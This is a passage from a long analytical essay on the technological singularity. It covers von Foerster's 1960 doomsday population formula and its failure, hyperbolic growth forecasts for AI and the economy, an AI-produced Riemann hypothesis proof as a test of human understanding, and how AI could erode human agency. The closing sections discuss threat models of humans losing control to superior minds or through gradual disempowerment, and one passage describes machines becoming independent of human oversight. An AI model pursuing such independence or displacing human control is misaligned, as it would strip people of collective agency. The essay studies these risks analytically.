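Readers disagreed about how serious this was. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations". The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found an earlier version in von Foerster's papers that had humanity "choke" to death. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He defended the article in print against its critics and never wrote about population again.

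### How the forecast failed

The formula did well for three decades. The table compares it with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population fell behind it from about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The accounts differ little because the formula's figures and the actual population were nearly equal in those years.

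The formula's assumption that a larger population grows faster failed long before its population totals did. In the formula the growth rate can only rise, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the formula's publication, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The error took thirty years to show in the totals because the population had started above the curve.

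Birth rates then fell without any central mechanism to lower them. MacEachern puts the global rate today at less than half that of 1960, roughly the cut von Foerster and his students had recommended. In 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may really have been betting on this outcome. If so, people avoided the singularity by making choices that the formula did not include.

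On 13 November 2026, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, Hindustan Times reports, where they debated whether predictions of catastrophe help to prevent it. The world had about 8.3 billion people, according to Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), and in dozens of countries the worry was now too few births.

### Yakovenko's re-analysis

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, which turns a hyperbola into a falling straight line. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030 if extended, close to the date predicted in 1960.

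But Yakovenko found that this line does not describe all of history. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that the population took 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold. It then accelerated gently until about 1700, along a curve that would become infinite in 3130. Around 1700 the population began to add people about four times as fast, and the projected date became 1,100 years earlier. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On his figures, Elizabeth I's estimate of the date would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, ten times the error that the 1960 paper gave for her. A date calculated from a growth curve is valid only while the conditions behind the curve last, and the curve cannot be used to predict when they will next change.

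After 2000 the points rise above the straight line. Yakovenko describes this with a small change to the formula:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²)/C

Long before t*, the term τ² is negligible and the formula reduces to the old hyperbola. At t*, it gives a peak of C/τ instead of infinity. In his fit, τ is 32 years and the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He suggests that the human lifespan determines the timescale at which hyperbolic growth has to stop, because the population would otherwise have to multiply within a fraction of a lifetime.

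This forecast shows a decline because its equation makes the future a mirror image of the past. The physicist Sergey Kapitza had earlier modified the same hyperbola by instead limiting the number of people added each year. In his version, population levels off and never declines. Both versions agree with the hyperbola for most of the past. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's because it puts the peak in yearly additions at t*, in 2030, but they peaked around 2000. Yakovenko's own version already looks doubtful because Interia's figure of 8.3 billion for November 2026 exceeds his maximum, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly below the United Nations figures.

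*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the 1960 hyperbola from a more general growth equation, using an approximation that is accurate only while the population multiplied by the strength of the feedback is small. The population grows large as the date approaches, so the approximation fails before the formula reaches infinity.

### Kurzweil's countdown and Kelly's objection

Kurzweil applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole history of life and technology. The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shows past turning points and the time from each one to the next. The gaps shrink towards the present, a pattern Kurzweil called exponential.

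Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He used a version of the chart for which the physicist Theodore Modis had supplied the dates, running from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, and the best fit was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where *y* is the number of turning points per year. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when a curve passes through every point, was 0.999. The formula gives about one major shift per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov pointed to 2027.

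The way people choose turning points could produce such a close fit, which makes it less impressive. Suppose a historian picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years, so each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. The rate is then 2 divided by the age, which is a hyperbola that becomes infinite today, with a constant close to Korotayev's. People know recent history in more detail and tend to divide it more finely, so their lists will usually point to a date near when they compiled them. Panov used different sources but may have had the same habit.

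Korotayev takes the regularity seriously, but he expects the pace of change to slow after an inflection point around 2029 rather than explode. Modis, whose dates made the calculation possible, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth always follows S-curves.

Kurzweil's own date of 2045 depends on a finite threshold, not on a curve becoming infinite. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he extrapolated the falling price of computing to the mid-2040s, when the computing capacity people build each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the break should come at a billion times human intelligence rather than at rough equality with it, which Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s.

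Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected that an exponential curve has no special point. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, he argued that such a curve seems to shoot upwards at whatever date the chart ends, so someone who drew it in 1800 would have seen the singularity arriving in 1800. His objection is mathematically sound, because e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt). Looking at the curve *s* years later only multiplies every value by the same number, and changing the vertical scale restores the original picture.

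Kelly's objection does not apply to a true hyperbola, which has a special date. But he also reported that the writer Kevin Drum had extended the countdown chart to the present and found that the singularity was happening now. The chart's time axis is logarithmic and counts backwards from the present, so the present lies infinitely far along it and any falling line can reach zero only there. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that extending such a chart is not valid. He had meant it only to show that change had accelerated.

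Kurzweil also agreed that exponential growth is smooth. He said that his metaphor was the event horizon, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He argued that growth becomes transformative once it reaches a certain size. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers, only a few thousand scientists noticed, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed society. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the shape of a curve can't provide a date. To know which doubling will matter, a forecaster has to know what people do with the technology.

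A reader of Kelly's newsletter later made a similar point against Kelly himself. In a phase transition, such as water freezing, conditions change smoothly but the structure changes abruptly, so a smooth curve can't rule out a sudden break. Kelly agreed and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now", long before an intelligence explosion.

### A date from five measures of AI

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post that applies the method to AI. He used five measures:

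- scores on MMLU, a test of language models;
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys from a model;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months;
- the share of code written by Copilot, a programming assistant.

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each series and tried many possible values of t*. If a series really curves towards a date, the fit is best at that date and worse on either side. If it is nearly straight, the fit keeps improving as t* moves further away, because a short piece of a distant hyperbola is almost a line. Four of the five series followed this second pattern. Only the count of "emergent" papers had a best-fitting date, in 2034.

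Pedersen acknowledges that little supports the date. The date comes from one series, and without that series it moves to the edge of the range he searched. The Copilot series has only two points, and his formula has two adjustable constants for each series, so the formula fits those points perfectly whatever the date. He later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, and the date did not change, because the MMLU series had no influence on it. The method also assumes that the present pattern will continue, but he expects the curve either to level off or to give way to something the model cannot represent.

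He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention to them accelerates, so the break will come in the human response. He calls this break the "social singularity", a phrase that other writers use differently. He means that people will lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines, and he thinks this process has already begun, citing layoffs, delayed regulation and falling trust in AI.

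None of that evidence enters the fit, and the claim about constant improvement does not follow from it. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, and a straight line on that scale represents exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot rise above 100 per cent, so they could not have followed a hyperbola to infinity however fast the models improved. The number of papers containing a fashionable word may also grow because there are more researchers or because vocabulary has changed. The post shows that one measure of interest in AI was accelerating, which is weak evidence that institutions are failing to keep up.

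### Explosive economic growth and its bottlenecks

Economists have derived finite dates from assumptions about how an economy works, without fitting a curve to its past. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks as data accumulate. Automation raises output and brings in more data, and the stock of data grows faster than exponentially. The paper proves that data and output become infinite within a finite time, and its upper limit on that time has the same form as 1/(εg) above.

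*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a similar loop in AI research, where AI systems add to the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better systems. Once AI does all of the research, progress becomes infinite at a finite date if *r*, a measure of the returns to research, is greater than 1. This threshold has the same role as the one in Good's intelligence explosion. The researchers who proposed the model interpret the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. The basic model also gives only a single date, without showing how uncertain that date is or how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

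A bottleneck can remove the infinity. Suppose that making a product takes equal time for computing and for physical work. If computing becomes ten times as fast, the total time falls to 55 per cent and output rises about 1.8-fold. If computing becomes infinitely fast, the physical work still takes as long as before, so output only doubles. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task that keeps output finite unless the amount of the task done, or the value of each extra unit of it, grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so critics could reply that robots will eventually do those too.

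How much this matters depends on how easily machines can replace labour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a standard family of models. If machines and labour mainly complement each other, adding machines cannot sustain growth for long unless technology also makes labour more productive. If machines can readily replace labour, accumulating them is enough to sustain growth. The paper treats infinite output as physically impossible in either case, but allows that growth could accelerate strongly.

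Finance imposes another limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models firms that can raise outside money only up to a fixed multiple of the capital they already have, and must pay for it. Under these conditions, capital cannot grow faster than exponentially, so it cannot become infinite at any finite date. The paper proposes checking for such limits by tracking growth in chip production and in the power supply to data centres. Strong feedback could still make the economy grow explosively as long as supply limits did not constrain it.

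*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that probably no one working on these models expects a literal infinity. It also says that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, "though not necessarily at a lower height on the graph". An AI research loop might stall after speeding up progress twofold or a thousandfold, and the same formula could fit either history until it failed.

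An infinite value therefore means that at least one assumption will fail by the date in question. We cannot tell from it which assumption will fail or what will follow, and other methods of prediction may still work. Demographers also project population by counting births and deaths by age, and that method gives a finite population for 2026. On the day for which the 1960 formula gives an infinite population, Interia reported a United Nations projection that the population would reach about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

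## Whether the future could exceed human understanding and experience

By 1998 Vinge had settled on a milder claim, that superhuman minds would bring progress harder to understand than any before. This claim depends on what people can understand, not on a date or a growth curve. Something can be beyond them because there is too much of it, it happens too fast, they lack the concepts for it, or they cannot have the experience it involves. Time, tools and teaching remove only some of these obstacles.

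### Four ways of being incomprehensible

The human genome has about three billion letters, and reading one letter a second without a break would take 95 years. Biologists therefore search it with computers and divide the work among themselves, so no single person understands all of it.

A hummingbird's wings beat about fifty times a second, too fast for people to see more than a blur, but a slow-motion film shows each stroke. A recording is little use to someone who has to react while events are happening, or who has to keep up with a stream that never stops. If researchers publish ten papers a day and their readers can absorb five, the unread pile grows by five a day, however simple each paper is.

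The linguist Noam Chomsky has described a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers. Rats can learn many mazes, but they would never learn this one, however much they practiced, because they cannot form the concept of a prime number. This is different from not having a concept yet. Archimedes knew nothing of genes, but a patient teacher could have explained them to him.

Finally, some things may lie beyond human experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a zoologist could know every physical fact about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to perceive the world that way. More teaching would not supply the experience, though a change to the body might, as a cochlear implant lets some deaf people hear. People can still explain and predict things they cannot experience, as when a physicist blind from birth masters optics.

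### A faster mind and a different mind

In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He called a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and gave the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters. At that speed, a year of thought takes 32 seconds. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking. It would produce too much, too quickly, for people to keep up, but its thoughts would be of a human kind, so someone who replayed a short stretch slowly could follow it.

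"Strong superhumanity" requires more than speed. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He expected that it would not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better.

Vinge's dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every difference between minds, but it doesn't show that any possible mind would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. A thousand years of human life produces new insight because people write down what they learn and their successors build on it. Calculus would have baffled the scholars of the year 1000, but students now learn it at school. To apply the example to humans, Vinge would need a separate reason to think that some ideas stay out of reach however long people work at them.

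Vinge's strongest claims about how strange the future would be concern experience. On his view, even a benign and successful transition would be alien to the people who began it. He thought that minds able to merge and copy parts of themselves would undercut the idea of a self, and that the new era would not fit ordinary notions of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds joined by slow communication. He also thought an immortal mind would have to grow, because one of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have for the one it started as.

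### McGinn, Deutsch and Roden

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989) that human understanding has permanent limits. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. The property may still be natural, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily.

McGinn's test case was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience. People can observe their experience through introspection, but not the brain behind it. They can perceive the brain through their senses, but only as an object in space, and McGinn thought that the concepts people invent to explain what they perceive stay close to what they perceive. He concluded that neither introspection nor the senses can lead people to the property that links the brain to experience.

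The claim about concepts is the weak step, because physicists explain what they observe with quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has perceived. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that rats are not puzzled by prime numbers, while people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. His objection is suggestive but not decisive, since someone may understand a question without being able to understand its answer. A long failure to find the answer does not settle the matter either, because a problem that is merely very hard can also go unsolved for a long time. McGinn's general point survives these objections. The human brain evolved and may well have limits, but people cannot easily tell from the inside where those limits are.

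The physicist David Deutsch holds the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He bases this partly on the fact that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper. Minds that explain things would then differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines. Deutsch applies this argument to Vinge and concludes that only the weak kind of superhumanity is possible.

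If Deutsch is right, the comparison with dogs fails, because people have crossed a threshold in the ability to explain that dogs have not, and he thinks there is no higher one. But the argument from computing does not establish this, since running a program is not the same as understanding it. Someone who worked through every step of Deep Blue's program on paper might still have no idea why its move was good. Deutsch therefore also needs human creativity to be universal, which nobody has proved. He argues that belief in a realm beyond explanation is no better than belief in the supernatural. That is a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but it does not guarantee that a human mind could hold all of them.

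The philosopher David Roden defines the posthuman by independence rather than intelligence. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he treats people, their institutions and their tools as one large system. His "disconnection thesis" is that something descended from this system becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to act independently of the system. A factory robot that depends on its owners for power, repairs and purpose would still be part of the system. It would become posthuman if it could secure all three for itself, even if it were no more intelligent than a person.

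Roden argues that nobody can say in advance how strange posthumans might be. Some philosophers hold that any agent must think or experience in a way that people could recognise. Roden replies that people have a poor grasp even of their own experience. For example, they can distinguish many more shades of colour side by side than they can recognise later, so they fail to grasp part of what they experience. He concludes that people could learn what posthumans are like only by making them or becoming them. This argument doesn't show that posthumans would be alien, since they could turn out to be easy to understand once they exist.

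### A checked proof that nobody yet understands

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced a large body of mathematics that tests these distinctions. Mathematicians could confirm that many of the results were true before they knew why. They used Lean, a programming language in which an author must spell out every definition and step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from basic logical axioms. For example, the kernel can check that 2 + 2 = 4 without understanding what numbers are, by replacing each 2 with "the number after the number after 0", applying the definition of addition, and finding the same expression on both sides.

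On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Reading all the manuscripts at one a day would take almost two years.

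The verification is incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have computer-checkable proofs and that human validation of the whole collection could take years. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, according to a Retraction Watch count in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, thezvi (2026) noted in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI had warned that results without such proofs might contain mistakes.

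Some of the papers were hard to read simply because they were badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A good rewrite could fix that. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett gives a clearer example of checking without understanding. He writes that he downloaded all of the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but did not claim to understand any of them.

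One of OpenAI's results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals 0. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Some are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers with real part 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the hypothesis but still astonished specialists.

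On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people care about, so the communities used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged a run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) in which one checker accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that make up the proof in 3 minutes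 and 15 seconds.

A person reading one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about twelve years just to read the code. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the work, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

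Much of the difficulty turned out to be length. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines, written for readability, and a compact one of about 76,000. At the same reading speed, the compact version would take less than three working weeks. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent checks found no errors in it, and that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure several news outlets had repeated.

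A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also ran checks on the code, has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the 265-page draft of 22 November. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has set out the core argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by a very large number, and to combine this with an upper limit on their size. For instance, a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot be smaller than 1,000. Other projects have produced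 accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI wrote much of them and no independent human reviewer has reviewed them in full.

Nothing found in the proof so far is closed to human minds in McGinn's sense, although Elon Musk welcomed it as the arrival of the "Singularity" (NDTV, 2026). The code builds only on Mathlib, so its author had to define every new object in terms that ultimately go back to definitions people wrote. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. This resembles what Tao predicted in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, when he said he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. But people can understand each step and still miss the idea that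 connects them, so the use of familiar mathematics does not guarantee that someone will find a short explanation.

People may also be able to prove the theorem without a machine. On the same day as Alpöge, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Mathematicians are still examining Masullo's proof. If it holds up, at least one explanation of the theorem is within human reach, whatever happens to Claude's proof.

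De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof. A reader who follows such a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. They concede that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialities, but in those cases someone normally understands each part. At first, there may have been parts of the Riemann proof that nobody understood. Their objection concerns what readers gain from the proof and does not bear on whether the theorem is true.

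International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting results, until each has "its right proof rather than its first proof". On that view, the failure to understand the proof in November 2026 was a stage in the work, although nobody knows how long that stage will last.

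### Incomprehensible to whom

People who live before a change usually cannot understand it. A scribe in 1400 could not have understood a dispute over software licences, because he had no concept of software. Roden's argument applies to people in this position, who have to judge posthumans before any exist. But every large change in history was beyond the understanding of earlier generations, so their ignorance cannot distinguish a singularity from other large changes.

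People who live through a change encounter it gradually. They learn the parts they need, invent words for what is new and raise children who find it normal. When Vinge began writing in the 1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to become familiar to the public. By 1993, the delay seemed to him closer to eighteen months. He took this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, but it also means that people were absorbing strange ideas faster. The Riemann proof went from 17 million unexplained lines to a partial explanation in days.

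People can adapt to things they don't understand. Most people use a telephone confidently without knowing how it works, and mathematicians could build on the Riemann hypothesis for years without knowing why it is true. Adapting also takes time, and people fall further behind if each change gives way to the next before they have learned it. Vinge thought the world might be transformed within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or even within a day or two. At that pace, people might adapt only after the important events were over.

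AI can speed up learning as well as discovery, as the guides to the Riemann proof show. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no comparable program checks whether an explanation in ordinary language gives the real reason the proof works. A fluent but misleading explanation could leave readers feeling that they understood the proof. For now, experts have to judge the explanations, which is slower than running a checker.

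Only a limit on human concepts or experience could make a change incomprehensible to everyone, however long it lasted. McGinn's argument allows for such a limit but doesn't show that superhuman minds would exceed it. Even if they did, whether the change was incomprehensible to everyone would depend on who counts as human. Vinge's best hope was that people would become their own successors by enlarging their minds. People with enlarged minds might understand their world as well as people today understand theirs. Unaltered people would have to rely on them for explanations, and McGinn and Deutsch would disagree about whether those explanations could always succeed.

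## How converging trends could remove human agency

Vinge expected people to lose control to superior minds. Other writers think people could lose control without any superior mind, through convergent trends. These are separate developments, such as automation and competition, that all tend to reduce human involvement. To judge this argument, we first need to know what people would lose.

### Agency and how to measure it

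Outcomes can depend on one person's choices (individual agency) or on a group's (collective agency), and either can exist without the other. Every driver in a traffic jam has chosen when to leave and which road to take, but no driver can clear the jam alone. A city council can reduce it by charging drivers to use busy roads, though this also limits individual drivers' choices. A society could therefore give its members more choice as consumers every year while losing its ability to change its direction as a group.

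Agency is also different from welfare. A prisoner may eat better and live longer than a poor farmer but decides far less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares people in an economy run by AI with cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but neither understand nor influence the system that provides them. People's incomes alone therefore can't show whether they still have agency.

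In 2005, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure of influence called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later perceives:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

*A* is the action and *S* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. *I* is their mutual information, the average number of bits that someone who saw *S* would learn about *A*. *I* depends on how often the agent chooses each action, and empowerment is the highest value of *I* that any pattern of choice could produce. If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Four actions with four distinct outcomes give 2 bits, and the same four actions with only two outcomes give 1 bit. If all four lead to one outcome, empowerment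 is 0, because the person's choice of action doesn't affect the outcome.

Additional actions increase an agent's empowerment only if they have different effects. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent whose 100 actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one of the 100 has a different effect, empowerment rises to 1 bit, the same as for two actions with two outcomes. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp nine times out of ten and the other button's lamp the rest of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

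The measure can also distinguish individual from collective agency. Suppose 101 people choose between two candidates by vote, and the first hundred votes split 60 to 40. The last voter has no empowerment over the result, because the same candidate wins either way. The whole electorate, treated as one agent, has 1 bit of empowerment.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it doesn't fall when people choose not to use their influence. But it ignores what they want, so it can be badly misleading. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give an example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is seven switches unrelated to the goals. On each move the person can flip one switch or do nothing,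 so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but the person can't attain any goal. With the second set, the person can reach any of the four goals on any of the three moves, or none at all. That makes only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switches, even though they are useless to the person.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of power based on how likely a person would be to attain each goal they might have, if they tried. This measure comes closer to agency, but it still takes the goals as given. If an advertiser could make people want something and then sell it to them, those people would score well even though they had not formed the goal themselves.

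### Ellul and Winner on technology without direction

The idea that technology can escape human direction is older than the debate about AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued for it in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He wrote about "technique", his term for every method people adopt for its efficiency, including accounting, propaganda and management as well as machines. He thought the choice between methods had become automatic. Once people can compare two methods by their measured results, they choose the more efficient one, and anyone who prefers the other has to justify the lost efficiency. In his view, a person still makes the choice, but anyone else in the same position would choose the same method.

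Ellul also thought that techniques multiply, because each one creates problems that take further techniques to solve. Cars bring traffic, and traffic brings signals, licences and insurance. As the techniques come to depend on one another, a society finds it hard to reject one and keep the rest.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner developed the idea that technology can get out of control. On his account, this happens largely because people stop trying to direct it, not because machines have a will of their own. One of his main concepts was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school may introduce tests to improve its teaching and end up teaching whatever the tests can measure. Winner also described a drift in which people accept the unintended consequences of large technical systems.

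Critics call this kind of argument technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates social change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks much of human history contradicts it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a narrower claim, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, that people may be free to refuse a technology for a time, but economic and military competition limits which refusals can last. A farmer can do without a tractor, but if his neighbours' tractors halve the price of grain, he can hold out only until his savings run out. Roland is right that people decide whether to adopt a technology, but the decision means little if those who refuse go out of business.

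### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. They give two reasons. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have an implicit reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative; even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than the explicit controls, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

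If AI took over most of the work, institutions would no longer need people, and people's explicit controls over those institutions would weaken too. For example, a strike would put no pressure on an employer that could do without the strikers. This could happen if companies, officials and consumers just kept choosing the cheaper or more convenient option, even if no AI disobeyed anyone or sought power.

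The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The bottlenecks that keep output finite in some models of economic growth would also protect human influence, because people can bargain over essential tasks that only they can do. If many such tasks remain, people keep much of their leverage, no matter how fast everything else gets.

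### Replacement of labour

The first channel begins when a machine can do a job for less than a worker's wage. Employers buy the machine, and the worker's wages go instead to whoever owns or supplies the machine. The worker loses an income, the power to withhold labour and some influence as a customer. These losses could be large across a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output.

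They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose an economy's output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Labour income rises from 60 to 100, so at constant prices workers can buy two-thirds more. But all other income rises from 40 to 900, and businesses will increasingly produce what its recipients buy.

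The 900 still belongs to someone. If it reaches people as dividends or state benefits, people as a whole keep their income, although workers lose their share. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore also requires AI systems to make more of the decisions about how to use the money. At the extreme, almost all economic activity would go into computing for purposes unrelated to human needs.

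Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy looks wealthy. This could happen if AI operations bid against people for things in limited supply, such as land and energy, even if entertainment became almost free. In the example above, suppose the amount of land stays the same while its price rises tenfold, in line with output. Labour's income of 100 then buys as much land as 10 did before, a sixth of what workers could once afford.

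Replacing labour also reduces the state's reliance on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this reliance helped make governments more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies might be in the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

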